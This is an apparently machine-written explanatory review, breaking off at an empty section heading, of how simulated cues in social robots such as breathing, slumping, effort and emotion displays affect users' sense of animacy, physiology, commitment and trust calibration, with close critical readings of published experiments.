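# Simulated bodily and emotional cues in social robots and their effect on user trust

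## What are simulated cues, and when is trust in a robot well placed?

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze, touch or other social signals. People use them as tutors, receptionists, carers and companions. Suppose one has spent half an hour fetching water and chatting with residents in a care home. Its shoulders drop, its head tips forward and its speaker plays a sigh. A resident tells it to go and have a rest.

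The robot's slump and sigh are simulated cues, meaning displays of a bodily or emotional state that the robot does not have in the sense a person would. Engineers have also built robots that seem to breathe, strain, grieve or feel pain. According to *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, social robotics aims to make machines whose social performances lead users to see them as conversation partners rather than tools. Giving a robot a body that seems to have states of its own is one way to do this.

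The slump might change how the resident sees the robot, perhaps as more alive or just more feeble. It might change what the resident does, such as getting up to fetch the next glass. It might also make the resident's idea of what the robot can do more or less accurate. These effects are separate, so finding one in an experiment does not show that the others occurred.

### Cues with a machine state behind them, and cues without

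If the robot slumps because its battery has fallen to 10%, the slump is a state-linked cue, because a measured condition of the machine drives it. The robot doesn't feel tired, but a resident who thinks "it's tired" is right that it will soon stop and needs its charger. If a designer instead put the same slump on a thirty-minute timer to make the robot look more alive, it would be an unlinked cue, one that corresponds to no condition of the machine. The resident would see the same slump from across the room, even though the battery might be full.

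Most cues can come in either version:

| Cue | State-linked | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | The chest moves faster as the processor heats up | The chest rises and falls at a fixed rate whenever the robot is on |
| Fatigue | The posture sags as the battery runs down | The robot pants after lifting a box that barely loaded its motors |
| Gaze | The head turns toward a face that the camera has found | Animated eyes wander on a timer |
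| Emotion | A worried face appears when speech recognition fails | A sad face accompanies a sad story |

Sony's robot dogs have long used cues linked to their actual state. Sony's *Letting aibo charge the built-in battery on its own (Self-charging)* explains that when the current aibo runs low on power, a light on its neck flashes and it walks around until it finds its charging station, where it lies down. According to the *AIBO Quick Guide*, owners of an older model could ask "Are you hungry?" and read the remaining charge from the robot's lights, so its simulated hunger reflected the real battery level.

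Other products now on sale are harder to classify, such as Somnox's breathing sleep companion, which people cuddle in bed. The device senses the user's breathing, matches its rhythm, and then gradually shifts toward a rate intended for deep sleep. Its motion follows the user's breathing, but is unlinked as a sign of the machine's own condition.

LOVOT is a small wheeled home robot from the company GROOVE X. Its skin feels warm because its fabric layer circulates heat generated inside the body, according to LOVOT's *Emotional Robotics*. The warmth does show that the computer is running, but it falsely suggests that the robot has blood. The eyes are two displays that show six layers of imagery, with designed blinks and pupils. LOVOT sees through cameras in a horn on top of its head, including one with a view in all directions, so anyone who assumes it can't see them because its eyes point the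 other way is mistaken.

Some robots also display moods. The app for Moflin, a furry companion robot sold by Casio, shows its current feelings on an "emotion map" with regions such as Joy, Calm, Anxious and Lonely. Patting, hugging or talking to Moflin moves it toward the positive emotions, while neglecting or startling it moves it toward the negative ones. The display therefore follows some record in the software, and a "lonely" reading does indicate that nobody has handled Moflin much. It does not indicate a need, as a low-battery reading would. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the variable would exist without the display. Battery charge would, but a loneliness score probably wouldn't, so a cue that accurately tracks that score is state-linked only in a weak sense.

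The makers do not hide any of this, though a buyer has to read more than one of their statements to learn it. Casio advertises Moflin as having "emotions like a living creature", but its answers to common questions state that Moflin has no actual emotions and that AI simulates its expressions. GROOVE X introduces LOVOT with the line "It isn't alive, but it is heart-warming", while LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions before purchase* attributes the robot's voice to "its internal state (its feelings)". Philosophers and ordinary users differ on whether such displays deceive people.

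### How designers produce a cue

The simplest method is scripted animation. An animator makes a movement or a sound in advance, and the robot plays it when triggered, for example by a timer or a keyword. *Talk, Render, Act* (2026) describes a progression from BEAT, a program that used explicit rules to turn text into synchronised speech, gaze and gesture, to animator-authored expressions for the robot Haru, and then to recent systems in which language models generate much of the behaviour.

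In a second method, the designer picks a variable the robot can measure and writes a function that maps it to the movement of a joint. For a slump, the torso might stay upright while the battery charge *b* is above 20% and lean forward by 30° × (1 − *b*/0.20) below that. At 10% charge the robot leans 15°, and at 5% it leans 22.5°. People can then read the charge from the robot's posture, but how well they can do so depends on the function. With a threshold of 80%, the robot would look worn out with most of its charge left, even though the cue would still be state-linked.

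In the newest method, a language model chooses the expression. Reachy Mini, a desk robot from Pollen Robotics, works this way in a conversation app that Schaeff describes in *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini*. The app streams microphone audio to a speech model, by default Google's Gemini Live, along with a list of functions the model may call, including "play_emotion". When the model calls that function, the app queues a recorded clip (happy, sad, surprised and so on), and a control loop running 60 times a second moves the motors. The loop adds to the clip a head sway computed from the speech audio and a turn of the head toward any face the camera is tracking. The robot thus combines all three methods. When the queue is empty, it starts an idle "breathing" motion, a gentle up-and-down sway with its antennas, which Schaeff says is there so that it "always looks alive".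 If nobody speaks for 15 seconds, the app prompts the model to dance, show an emotion, look around or do nothing, so silence alone can trigger a display of emotion.

Reachy Mini's emotions are still prerecorded clips. In *ELLA* (2026), a home robot that tells stories to help young children learn language, the model generates the expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5 divides a timestamped transcript of the story into segments. The system generates a behaviour for each segment, taking the earlier ones into account so that the mood doesn't change abruptly. GPT-5 then turns the description of the face into code that animates it.

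*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and skips the description. As a language model produces each word or word fragment, it computes internal activations called hidden states. The method computes three numbers from each hidden state, for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, and uses them to drive a robot face with 29 independently moving parts. The face first moved after 0.96 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for a system that waits for the whole reply before labelling its emotion. When the pleasantness of a reply shifted partway through, the face shifted in the matching direction 87.5% of the time, compared with about 50% (chance) for a single label held throughout.

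Most expressions that a language model chooses are unlinked, because a sad face follows only from the words. *Emo-H2A* is a less clear case because it bases the face on hidden states, which are a measured condition of the machine and would exist without any face. But the result that Liu and colleagues report is that the face matches the emotional course of the reply, and a face could do that equally well for a character in a bedtime story.

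### Why people respond to machines they know to be machines

The resident who tells the robot to rest probably knows that it is a robot. Work by Clifford Nass and others in the 1990s suggested that this knowledge makes less difference than one would expect. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* recounts that people applied social rules such as politeness to computers while knowing that computers have no feelings or selves. The idea that people treat computers this way is called "computers are social actors". Its proponents thought people did this out of habit, not because they were fooled. As *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* restates their account, people have no other habits ready for dealing with a thing that talks back, so they use the ones they have for dealing with each other.

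That account predicts that the effect should fade as people get used to a technology, and this seems to have happened with desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for chatbots, which are still new and give off richer social signals. Most people have met few robots, so their reaction in the first ten minutes with one may not last through a year of living with it.

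Besides novelty, other factors affect how much people anthropomorphise, or attribute human qualities to things that are not human. *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) summarises a theory of these factors by Nicholas Epley and colleagues. According to the theory, people anthropomorphise more when they don't have a good understanding of how a thing works and fall back on what they know best, which is people. They also do it more when they badly want to explain or understand its behaviour, and when they are short of human company. All three conditions would apply strongly to a lonely care-home resident trying to understand why an unfamiliar machine has just sighed.

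It is less clear what such a person believes. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people know a robot is an artifact and engage with the character it depicts, somewhat as they do with a puppet or a film. Other researchers object that during a real interaction people treat the robot itself as the agent. Zlotowski and colleagues make a related point about questionnaires. A participant who ticks "happy" may mean only that the robot would be happy if it were a person, much as one says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A high score for perceived sadness is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks the robot is sad.

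In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) use "anthropomorphism" for the human-like qualities that users attribute to a robot and "anthropomimesis" for the human-like features that a developer designs into it, knowingly or not. The slump in the motor program is anthropomimesis, while the resident's thought that the robot is tired is anthropomorphism. Each can occur without the other. People anthropomorphise machines with no human features, and a robot with too many can seem fake to them.

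The distinction affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Axelsson and Shevlin would place more of the responsibility on the user if the user's idiosyncratic reading of the robot causes the trouble, and on the designer if an aggressively human-like design causes it. They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, where the designer may be responsible even for a restrained design. They also concede that current measures blur the robot's design with what users attribute to it. For instance, a widely used database of robots counts physical features such as noses and eyelashes to predict how human a robot will seem. An experiment on a simulated cue can separate the two more cleanly, because researchers vary the design and then measure the attribution.

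### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers mean several things by trust in a robot. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, makes the usual distinction between cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that something is competent and reliable. Affective trust grows out of emotional bonds and a sense of being cared for. With a robot, it is the feeling that the machine means well and is safe to be open with. Reliance differs from both because it is what a person does based on the robot's advice or action, whatever they say about trusting it.

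Some sociologists doubt that the word "trust" applies to robots. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that trust between people is a mutual commitment, and that a trusted person can betray you. A robot can disappoint by breaking down or by being less able than it seemed, but it has no interests for which to betray anyone. This objection hardly applies to cognitive trust, which needs only an expectation about performance. It applies more strongly to affective trust, though part of that trust still depends on facts. Whether a robot is safe to confide in depends on what it records, and Casio says that Moflin neither understands nor records speech. But no such fact could justify the feeling that Moflin is fond of you.

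*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) gives a simple formal account of whether a person's cognitive trust in a robot matches what the robot merits. Let *p* be the probability that the robot will do a task successfully and *t* the user's estimate of *p*. Trust is calibrated when *t* = *p*. Overtrust is *t* > *p*, and undertrust is *t* < *p*.

Suppose a resident thinks the robot has a 60% chance of fetching the right item, and a simulated cue raises that estimate to 75%. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the cue improves calibration, because the resident's underestimate shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. If the robot is right only 50% of the time, the cue worsens calibration, because the resident's overestimate grows from 10 points to 25. The cue helps if the robot's true success rate is above 67.5%, halfway between the two estimates,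 and harms if it is below that. A finding that a cue raised trust therefore can't show that people now trust the robot too much unless the robot's success rate is also known.

Whether the new estimate changes what a resident does depends on how likely they think they are to succeed without the robot. Okamura and Yamada assume that people hand a task over when they rate the machine's chance of success above their own. A resident who correctly puts their own chance at 0.70 would have done the job themselves before the cue, but will leave it to the robot afterwards. The chance of success then rises from 70% to 90% with the good robot and falls from 70% to 50% with the bad one. A resident whose own chance is 0.80 still does the job themselves after the cue, so the cue changes their trust in the robot but not their reliance on it.

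In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes, choosing automatic or manual inspection at each checkpoint. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. A reliability indicator was always on screen, but participants who saw only that indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much. Four other groups each got one kind of warning at that point: a red sign, a falling tone, a sentence, or a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state. One of these four groups judged when to rely on the drone significantly better than the group without warnings.

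A signal can also lead users to trust a robot more or less than its performance warrants. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) ran an online search-and-rescue game in which players decided each round whether to accept a robot's findings without seeing them. When a robot that had been scoring well announced that it would not be able to identify targets in the next round, the number of players who accepted fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had been losing points apologised and promised to do better, the number rose from 10 to 18. Both changes were in the wrong direction given the robot's past performance, though players learned to ignore the messages after about two rounds. These results are preliminary and come from small groups, and the study tested sentences rather than bodily cues such as sighs.

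Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those with more cognitive trust also judged their trust to be better calibrated. Rehman stresses that this judgement may be wrong. Checking it requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

Such evidence is hard to get from Wizard of Oz studies, a common method in this field in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants take to be autonomous. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, used this method with a 32-centimetre humanoid that played a guessing game alongside each participant, with a chocolate at stake. After the robot turned mean or played against its partner, ratings of its moral trustworthiness dropped clearly (p = 0.003), while the drop in performance trust fell short of significance (p = 0.07). The study had only 14 usable participants, and the betrayal always came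 fourth in the same sequence of five stages, so the result only hints that the two kinds of trust can change separately. The method lets researchers test a behaviour before anyone can build a robot that produces it unaided. But the robot's apparent competence is the operator's, so the study has no true success rate for the robot unless the researchers script one.

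## What does a robot's breathing do to the people near it?

Breathing is one of the easiest simulated cues to build, because it needs only a single motor moving back and forth and no hidden operator. Researchers have added it to plush animals, a talking toy, a desk robot and an industrial arm. Most of them studied whether it makes a robot seem alive, or whether it excites or calms a person holding one, and hardly any studied its effect on trust.

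### How a machine breathes

Breathing robots that people hold usually have a ribcage that moves under fur. The Haptic Creature, a lap robot from the University of British Columbia, is a furry fibreglass shell about 33 cm long that resembles a small mammal of no particular species. Its ribs rise and fall, and it can also purr and stiffen its ears. A more recent plush robot has wishbone-shaped plastic ribs, which a motor pulls with fishing line. Cang (2016) asked 20 people to judge breathing patterns on robots with only one moving part, and they could still recognise emotional qualities in the patterns.

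An industrial arm has no chest, so designers move its joints instead. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) turned an arm's shoulder and elbow in opposite directions, so that it rises and falls gently without much disturbing its work. The motion follows the user's breathing, measured by a sensor on the collarbone. The software adds up ten consecutive readings, subtracts the previous total and scales the difference to a number *r* between −1 and 1. It then turns the shoulder by 6° × *r* and the elbow by 4° × *r*. Because *r* depends on how fast the breath is changing, the arm moves fastest in the middle of an inhale and slows near the top.

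Yoshida, Nakatani and Yonezawa describe a 25-centimetre stuffed toy in *Breathing Expression for Intimate Communication Corresponding to the Physical Distance and Contact*. The toy moves its belly and blows air as it talks, more strongly where the recorded voice has more of the high frequencies that make speech sound breathy.

MOFU is a fluffy, ball-shaped robot on wheels whose whole body swells from 21 to 28 cm tall and shrinks again. Its frame is a "Jitterbug", a set of linked faces that twist as they spread apart. The wheels can turn the base the other way to cancel the twist, so the robot seems only to grow and shrink.

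### Does it seem alive?

MOFU's makers have run the largest test. Mogi, Saito and Nakata (2026), in *MOFU*, showed 498 people in Japan one 20-second video each and had them rate the robot's animacy, meaning how alive it seemed, on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, 210 of these people saw the robot stay in one place while it expanded and contracted, turned from side to side, did both or did neither. The mean ratings were:

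| | No turning | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| **No expansion** | 2.12 | 2.61 |
| **Expansion** | 2.96 | 3.17 |

Both movements raised the ratings, and expansion had the larger effect. Its partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, was 0.18, against 0.05 for turning. But the difference between expansion alone and turning alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). A robot that expands seems more alive than a motionless one, though perhaps not much more than one that turns in place.

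Mogi, Saito and Nakata's earlier 2025 preprint of *MOFU* reported different results, with turning having no overall effect and adding nothing once the robot was expanding. The results differ because the labels on the statistics for two of the four groups are swapped between the two versions. The journal article is the better version to cite on whether expansion is especially effective.

Mogi and colleagues gave MOFU a constant six-second cycle to test expansion without a recognisable breathing rhythm. However, ten cycles a minute is close to a slow human breathing rate, so some viewers may have seen breathing anyway.

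The team also expected two robots to seem more alive than one, because people in earlier studies had responded better to praise or apologies from two robots. The second experiment found no significant difference (p = 0.244). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 points in favour of two robots to 0.11 in favour of one, so a modest benefit remains possible. The two robots ignored each other, and a pair that interacted might have scored higher. In the third experiment, a MOFU that turned and expanded as it travelled scored 3.16, against 2.62 for one that only travelled. That comparison had 81 viewers instead of the planned 128, and the higher score could be due to the turning, the expansion or both.

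Even the highest of these means is close to the middle of the scale, and nobody in the study touched or heard the robot. Touch may matter, since the 23 students who listened to Yoshida and colleagues' breathing toy found it more lifelike when they had a hand on it. Some felt uncomfortable with an ear close to its mouth, which the team attributed to overly vivid expressions. But the toy breathed in all eight conditions, so the results don't isolate the effect of breathing.

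In *Designing Social Cues for Collaborative Robots*, Terzioglu, Mutlu and Sahin (2020) applied three principles from character animation to an industrial arm of the kind that works beside people in factories. To give the arm appeal, they posed it like a head on a neck. Özcan (2021), in *Trust Attribution in Collaborative Robots*, adds that they put sunglasses on the gripper and made it "gaze" by pointing it at the person or at a spot in the shared workspace. They also smoothed the arm's movements into arcs and added breathing as a "secondary action", an animator's term for a small movement that accompanies the main one.

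In the first of two studies of a robot arm, breathing improved most measures of how people perceived the arm, while the effects of the other cues depended on one another. Wald and colleagues, summarising that work, list intelligence, animacy, social presence and likeability among the gains. In the second study, people found the arm more likeable and sociable with gaze cues alone, so a designer who only wants a friendlier arm may not need to add breathing.

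Wald and colleagues tested whether it helps if the arm breathes in time with its user. Their 26 participants steered the arm with a game controller while it followed either their own breath or a recording of other people's. When it followed their own breath, they felt more strongly that the arm was part of their body, though still only weakly (2.59 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale). Ratings of animacy, human-likeness and perceived safety did not change significantly. The arm breathed in both conditions, so the study tested the effect of synchrony rather than of breathing itself, and its results don't contradict the finding of Terzioglu and colleagues. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

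### Can a robot pass on fear by touch?

Witkower, Cang and colleagues (2026), in *Human psychophysiology is influenced by physical touch with a “breathing” robot*, tested what happens when a frightened person holds a robot that also seems frightened. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *Scientists show humans can “catch” fear from a breathing robot*. The participants were 103 students, mostly women and about 20 years old. Each wore headphones and a heart-rate sensor and held the plush robot with the fishing-line ribs against their chest. They watched a snail cross a plank and then a frightening scene from *The Shining*. The robot stayed still throughout for one group and breathed steadily at about 14 breaths a minute for a second. For the third, it breathed calmly until the frightening scene, then sped up to 30 breaths a minute.

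Heart rates rose most in the group whose robot began breathing faster. Witkower and colleagues' supplement to the paper reports average heart rates just after the scene, adjusted for each person's rate beforehand: 87.3 beats a minute with the fast-breathing robot, 84.6 with the calm one and 84.0 with the still one. Participants rated the fast-breathing robot as much more afraid, with a mean of 5.57, compared with 2.94 for the calm one and 2.91 for the still one. The supplement describes a scale from 1 to 5, but a mean of 5.57 implies that it went higher. The result held when the team excluded everyone who recognised the film.

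An effect of about three beats a minute is modest, as Witkower acknowledged to Dolan. It may also be less certain than it looks from the tiny p-values. The model uses many heart readings from each of the 103 people, so the follow-up tests have around 5,500 degrees of freedom, far more than one reading per person would give.

The data support a narrower claim than the University of Amsterdam, where Witkower works, made in announcing the study as evidence that fear is contagious even from a machine. The groups did not differ significantly in how much fear they reported, although those with the fast-breathing robot reported less positive mood. Dolan points out that participants answered minutes later, when their hearts had slowed again, so a brief fear could have gone unrecorded. A sudden, rapid thumping against the chest might also quicken anyone's heart, whatever it seemed to express. The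 study did not test this, since no group held a fast-breathing robot during the snail video. The team also did not measure participants' breathing. Eric Vanman, a psychologist who commented on the work in Scientific American's *Humans ‘catch’ fear from robots that breathe like they’re scared*, wanted future studies to do so, to see whether people were matching the robot's rhythm.

The experiment offers less support for the idea that a calm robot soothes people, since a calmly breathing robot did no better than a still one during a frightening film. Witkower told Dolan that calm breathing reduced heart rate, and Dolan describes it as a buffer against the film. These claims rest on heart rate rising significantly with the still robot but not with the calm one. In one of the supplement's models, though, the two increases are nearly identical (0.09 and 0.07 in standardised units) and fall on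 either side of the threshold for significance (p = 0.012 and p = 0.058). In the model that produced the adjusted heart rates, people with the calm robot ended up with a significantly higher heart rate than people with the still one, by 0.7 beats.

### Can it calm people?

Better evidence that a robot's breathing calms people comes from participants who were not frightened to begin with. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touch-Centered Calming Interaction with a Social Robot*, Sefidgar, MacLean and colleagues had 38 women stroke the Haptic Creature on their laps for 75 seconds while it breathed 20 times a minute, and for another 75 seconds while it was off. A board hid the robot from view and ear covers blocked its sound, so participants could sense its breathing only by touch.

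| Measure | Sitting without the robot | Stroking it, off | Stroking it, breathing | Effect size *d* (breathing vs off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1–9) | 5.53 | 5.55 | 6.63 | 0.79 |
| Anxiety (6–24) | 9.82 | 10.37 | 9.18 | 0.56 |
| Breaths per minute | 15.8 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 0.49 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 72.3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 0.54 |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. All four differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The bodily changes were small in absolute terms, about one heartbeat and half a breath a minute. Participants also had faster heart rates with the breathing robot than when sitting without it, which Sefidgar and colleagues attribute to the effort of stroking the robot. Self-rated arousal and skin conductance, two other measures of excitement, did not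 change significantly.

The study compared the breathing robot with one that was switched off, so it can't show whether the movement had to resemble breathing. A gentle rocking or a purr might have worked as well. The participants were also fond of animals and in a neutral mood. None had earlier experience with the Haptic Creature, and Sefidgar and colleagues warn that novelty could explain some of the effect.

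The participants' breathing slowed slightly when the robot was breathing, even though the robot breathed faster than they did. Matching its rhythm therefore doesn't explain why they relaxed. Sefidgar and colleagues suggest classical conditioning instead. People who have often felt a relaxed animal breathing during pleasant moments may have learned to relax when they feel similar breathing.

Other robots are designed for people to breathe along with them deliberately. *A Social Robot for Anxiety Reduction via Deep Breathing* (Matheus, Vázquez and Scassellati, 2022) introduced Ommie, which uses touch and sound to lead users through long inhales, holds and exhales. Users' anxiety scores dropped significantly on the same six-item questionnaire that Sefidgar and colleagues used. However, deep breathing can reduce anxiety without a robot, so the drop doesn't show what Ommie's moving body added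 to the exercise.

*Diaphragmatic breathing guidance using a humanoid robot* describes a study in which 18 people did a breathing exercise led by a humanoid robot after a procedure that made them anxious. Ten of them had a soft device that moved like a breathing body, and eight did not. Anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups, although those with the device described the robot as more natural and supportive. With groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, people may like a robot's breathing and find the robot supportive even when the exercise is what calms them.

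### What about trust?

None of the results so far measure trust or reliance. Mogi and colleagues measured only animacy. Witkower and colleagues report heart rates and emotions, and Sefidgar and colleagues report mood, anxiety and bodily signals. Özcan did study trust in a robot arm posed like the one Terzioglu and colleagues used, but with gaze and head gestures instead of breathing.

Feeling calm with a robot does not show affective trust, because things that do not involve trust, such as a warm bath, also relax people. Someone who relaxes with a breathing robot on their lap might go on to confide in it or follow its advice, but these experiments gave participants no chance to do either.

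People rated the breathing arm as more intelligent, which is the result closest to cognitive trust. Terzioglu and colleagues changed the arm's appearance and behaviour "with minimal impact on its functionality and performance", so it seemed more intelligent while doing its job about as well as before. This could be overtrust or a correction of undertrust, depending on how often the arm succeeds and how often people expect it to.

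A robot's breathing can also carry accurate information. *Using Respiration for Enhancing Human-Robot Dialogue* (Obi and Funakoshi, 2024) describes a small talking robot that bobs up and down in time with the user's breath, which it estimates from video. The software also uses the user's breath to predict whether they will speak in the next 200 milliseconds. The robot starts to talk only if the user is silent, the software predicts no speech, and the robot is on an exhale, so an inhale means it won't start talking yet. This makes the breathing partly a state-linked cue, even though the rhythm comes from the user.

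In an experiment that recorded 50 people's breathing with a measuring device instead of the camera, the prediction reduced how often the person and the robot talked over each other. Both the prediction and the synchronised breathing made people feel that this was less likely to happen. These findings are preliminary, and Obi and Funakoshi did not report whether anyone learned to read the exhale as a signal. If people did, they would have a more accurate idea of what the robot was about to do, which would slightly improve their calibration.

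### Does the calming effect need a false belief?

The women in Sefidgar and colleagues' study became less anxious with a breathing robot, though they had little reason to think it was alive. The recruitment notices had promised a "furry robot", the researchers had demonstrated it, and each woman felt it both on and off. If conditioning is the cause, no such belief is necessary, just as a recording of rain can help someone sleep who knows it isn't raining. Ommie's users need neither belief nor conditioning, since they can follow its rhythm as they would a metronome's.

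The robot might instead calm people because they think it *feels* calm. Witkower and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that the robot did not feel anything. Agreement averaged 5.79 for the calm robot, 4.85 for the still one and 3.05 for the fast-breathing one. The difference between the calm and still robots was not significant. Fast breathing evidently led people to credit the robot with feelings, at least on a questionnaire, but calm breathing did not. This is only indirect evidence about the women in the other experiment, because the calm robot in this study did not clearly calm anyone.

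However, Sefidgar and colleagues cite studies in which stroking a live animal lowered people's heart rate or blood pressure, while stroking a toy with a similar feel did not. If this was because the animal was alive, a robot might calm people only to the extent that it seems alive to them. But the animal's warmth or movement could also explain the difference. An experiment could give everyone the same breathing robot, show half of them the motor and the fishing line first, and measure both how alive they think it is and how calm they become. None of these experiments did so. A person with dementia might well be soothed by mistaking the robot for a cat, even if other people can be soothed without making that mistake.

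A subtler mistake is to take the robot's calm breathing as a sign that all is well. A sleeping dog's slow breathing is some evidence that nobody is at the door, because the dog would probably wake, but a robot set to 14 breaths a minute would keep that rate during a fire. Linking the breathing to the robot's own condition would not solve this and could create another problem. If its chest moved faster as its processor heated up, the breathing would accurately reflect the robot's state, but a routine software update might speed it up and raise the pulse of the person holding the robot.

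## Do people respond to a robot's tiredness and effort as they do to a person's?

A care-home resident who tells a slumping robot to have a rest is treating it much like a tired person. People have good reason to notice each other's effort. Székely and Michael argue in *Investing in Commitment* that effort is a sign of how much a person values a shared activity. In their example, you would like to leave a colleague's cocktail party early, but you may stay for a few hours if the colleague has obviously gone to a lot of trouble over the food and decorations, because leaving would disappoint them. Effort can also make people feel indebted. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) cite earlier research in which customers felt they should repay a firm for working hard on their behalf, even when the work didn't improve the service.

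Neither reason applies to a robot. It won't be disappointed if you leave, and its work only uses electricity and wears out its parts, which its owner pays for. People might still respond as if the reasons applied.

The experiments on this mostly concern effort rather than fatigue. In *The hard-working virtual agent in the service encounter boosts customer satisfaction*, Söderlund, Oikarinen and Tan (2022) write that some developers make robots simulate tiredness to seem less stilted and to make people more comfortable around them, but that little is known about how people perceive this.

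### A dull game with a robot partner

*The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment* (Székely, Powell and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a robot's effort makes people stick with a boring task. Participants at the University of Warwick played 20 rounds of the video game Snake with a partner. The participant steered the snake left and right and the partner steered it up and down to collect apples. The apples earned no reward and appeared more and more slowly. Participants could end a round at any time by pressing a key, and the researchers measured commitment by how long participants played before pressing it.

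The researchers told participants that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot playing over the internet from a laboratory in Genoa. They watched one video of iCub practising the game and another of it practising captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. Before each round, iCub supposedly had to solve a captcha to unlock the game. In half the rounds the captcha had 3 characters and took 4 to 8 seconds, and in the other half it had 12 characters and took 16 to 20 seconds. Participants saw stars appear one after another, then the solution. In fact, a simple algorithm played the partner's half of the game. There were no captchas to solve and the stars were a preprogrammed animation, so the effort was an unlinked cue.

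Participants kept playing about 13% longer after a hard captcha than after an easy one (83.5 seconds versus 74.0 on average), a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.54, p = 0.011). They gave up sooner in the second half of the session, but the gap between hard and easy captchas did not shrink significantly.

The extra ten seconds achieved almost nothing in the game because the delay before each new apple doubled every ten seconds. A minute into a round, the next apple was already more than a minute away. The analysis covers 26 people. The team excluded six others who had not finished enough rounds within the hour and were presumably the most persistent players.

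Székely and Michael had already run the same game with other partners, again analysing 26 people in each experiment:

| Who solved the captchas, as participants understood it | Playing time after an easy captcha | After a hard captcha | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person they had met in the waiting area | 78.3 s | 85.5 s | 0.48 |
| The robot iCub | 74.0 s | 83.5 s | 0.54 |
| An algorithm | 98.1 s | 99.1 s | 0.10 (not significant) |
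| The participants themselves | 85.3 s | 82.7 s | −0.11 (not significant) |

The last two rows help to rule out other explanations. People who waited for an algorithm did not play longer after hard captchas, which suggests that the longer wait for a hard captcha does not by itself make people want to get more out of the round. People who solved the hard captchas themselves did not play longer either, so the effect is probably not a general reluctance to let effort go to waste.

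On these figures, people responded to the robot's effort about as much as to a person's, and hardly at all to a program's. That conclusion depends on comparing separate experiments. Székely and colleagues say theirs differed from the algorithm experiment only in what participants believed about their partner, but one took place in England and the other in Hungary. They did not test whether the two effects differ. In a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference is close to the threshold for significance, either above or below it depending on the method. Participants also played longest with the algorithm, but the groups were so small that this may be chance.

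It is also unclear what made iCub more like a person than like a program. It has a face, a body and humanlike movements, and Székely and colleagues leave separating the effects of these to future work. Their participants saw the robot only in the two videos.

The experiment did not measure trust, and its result does not depend on trust. Székely and colleagues point out that trusting a partner means expecting it to do its share, which doesn't explain why you would keep doing yours. The cue changed what people did, possibly without changing their opinion of iCub's abilities.

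Research on effort in other joint tasks supports the same conclusion. Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, found that people worked harder, persisted longer and performed better when a partner had apparently done a difficult task first. In later work, Székely, McEllin and colleagues say the mental processes behind such effects are still unclear.

### A robot in the same room

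In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues had 35 people take turns teaching and learning from the robot iCub in person, while a hidden operator judged their answers and triggered the robot's responses. The robot demonstrated a sequence of five movements and repeated it if the person got it wrong. In one block of trials it slowed down for the repeat, taking 1.39 times as long over each movement, and in the other it rushed, taking 0.75 times as long. The person then taught the robot a five-letter word by drawing it in the air, and usually had to draw it again because the robot said it had not understood. The researchers predicted that people would slow down more for their second drawing when the robot had made the effort to slow down for its own repeat.

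On average they did not (p = 0.41). The claim in the paper's title is based on an interaction between the robot's behaviour and the order of the blocks (p = 0.007). People who met the careful robot first stopped slowing down once it began to rush, while people who met the rushing robot first kept slowing down when it became careful. Vignolo and colleagues conclude that participants were sensitive to changes in the robot's commitment.

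The statistics don't support that conclusion. With two blocks and two orders, this interaction is arithmetically the same as a change from the first block to the second. Both groups slowed down less in the second block, as they might if they were getting bored. The average reduction in hand speed fell from 23.7 to 14.8 (in the units of the recording) for people whose robot became careful, and from 18.7 to 2.3 for people whose robot began to rush. The second drop is bigger, but testing whether the drops differ is the same as testing the original prediction, which failed. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect, so a small one remains possible.

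The robot's behaviour affected two of the ten questionnaire ratings. People said they had learned more from the careful robot and had a better relationship with it. They may have been right about the learning. *An adaptive robot teacher boosts a human partner's learning performance* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment, found that people learned better from an iCub that slowed down for them. Participants here may therefore have liked the careful robot because it taught well, whether or not it seemed to be trying hard.

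### The labour illusion

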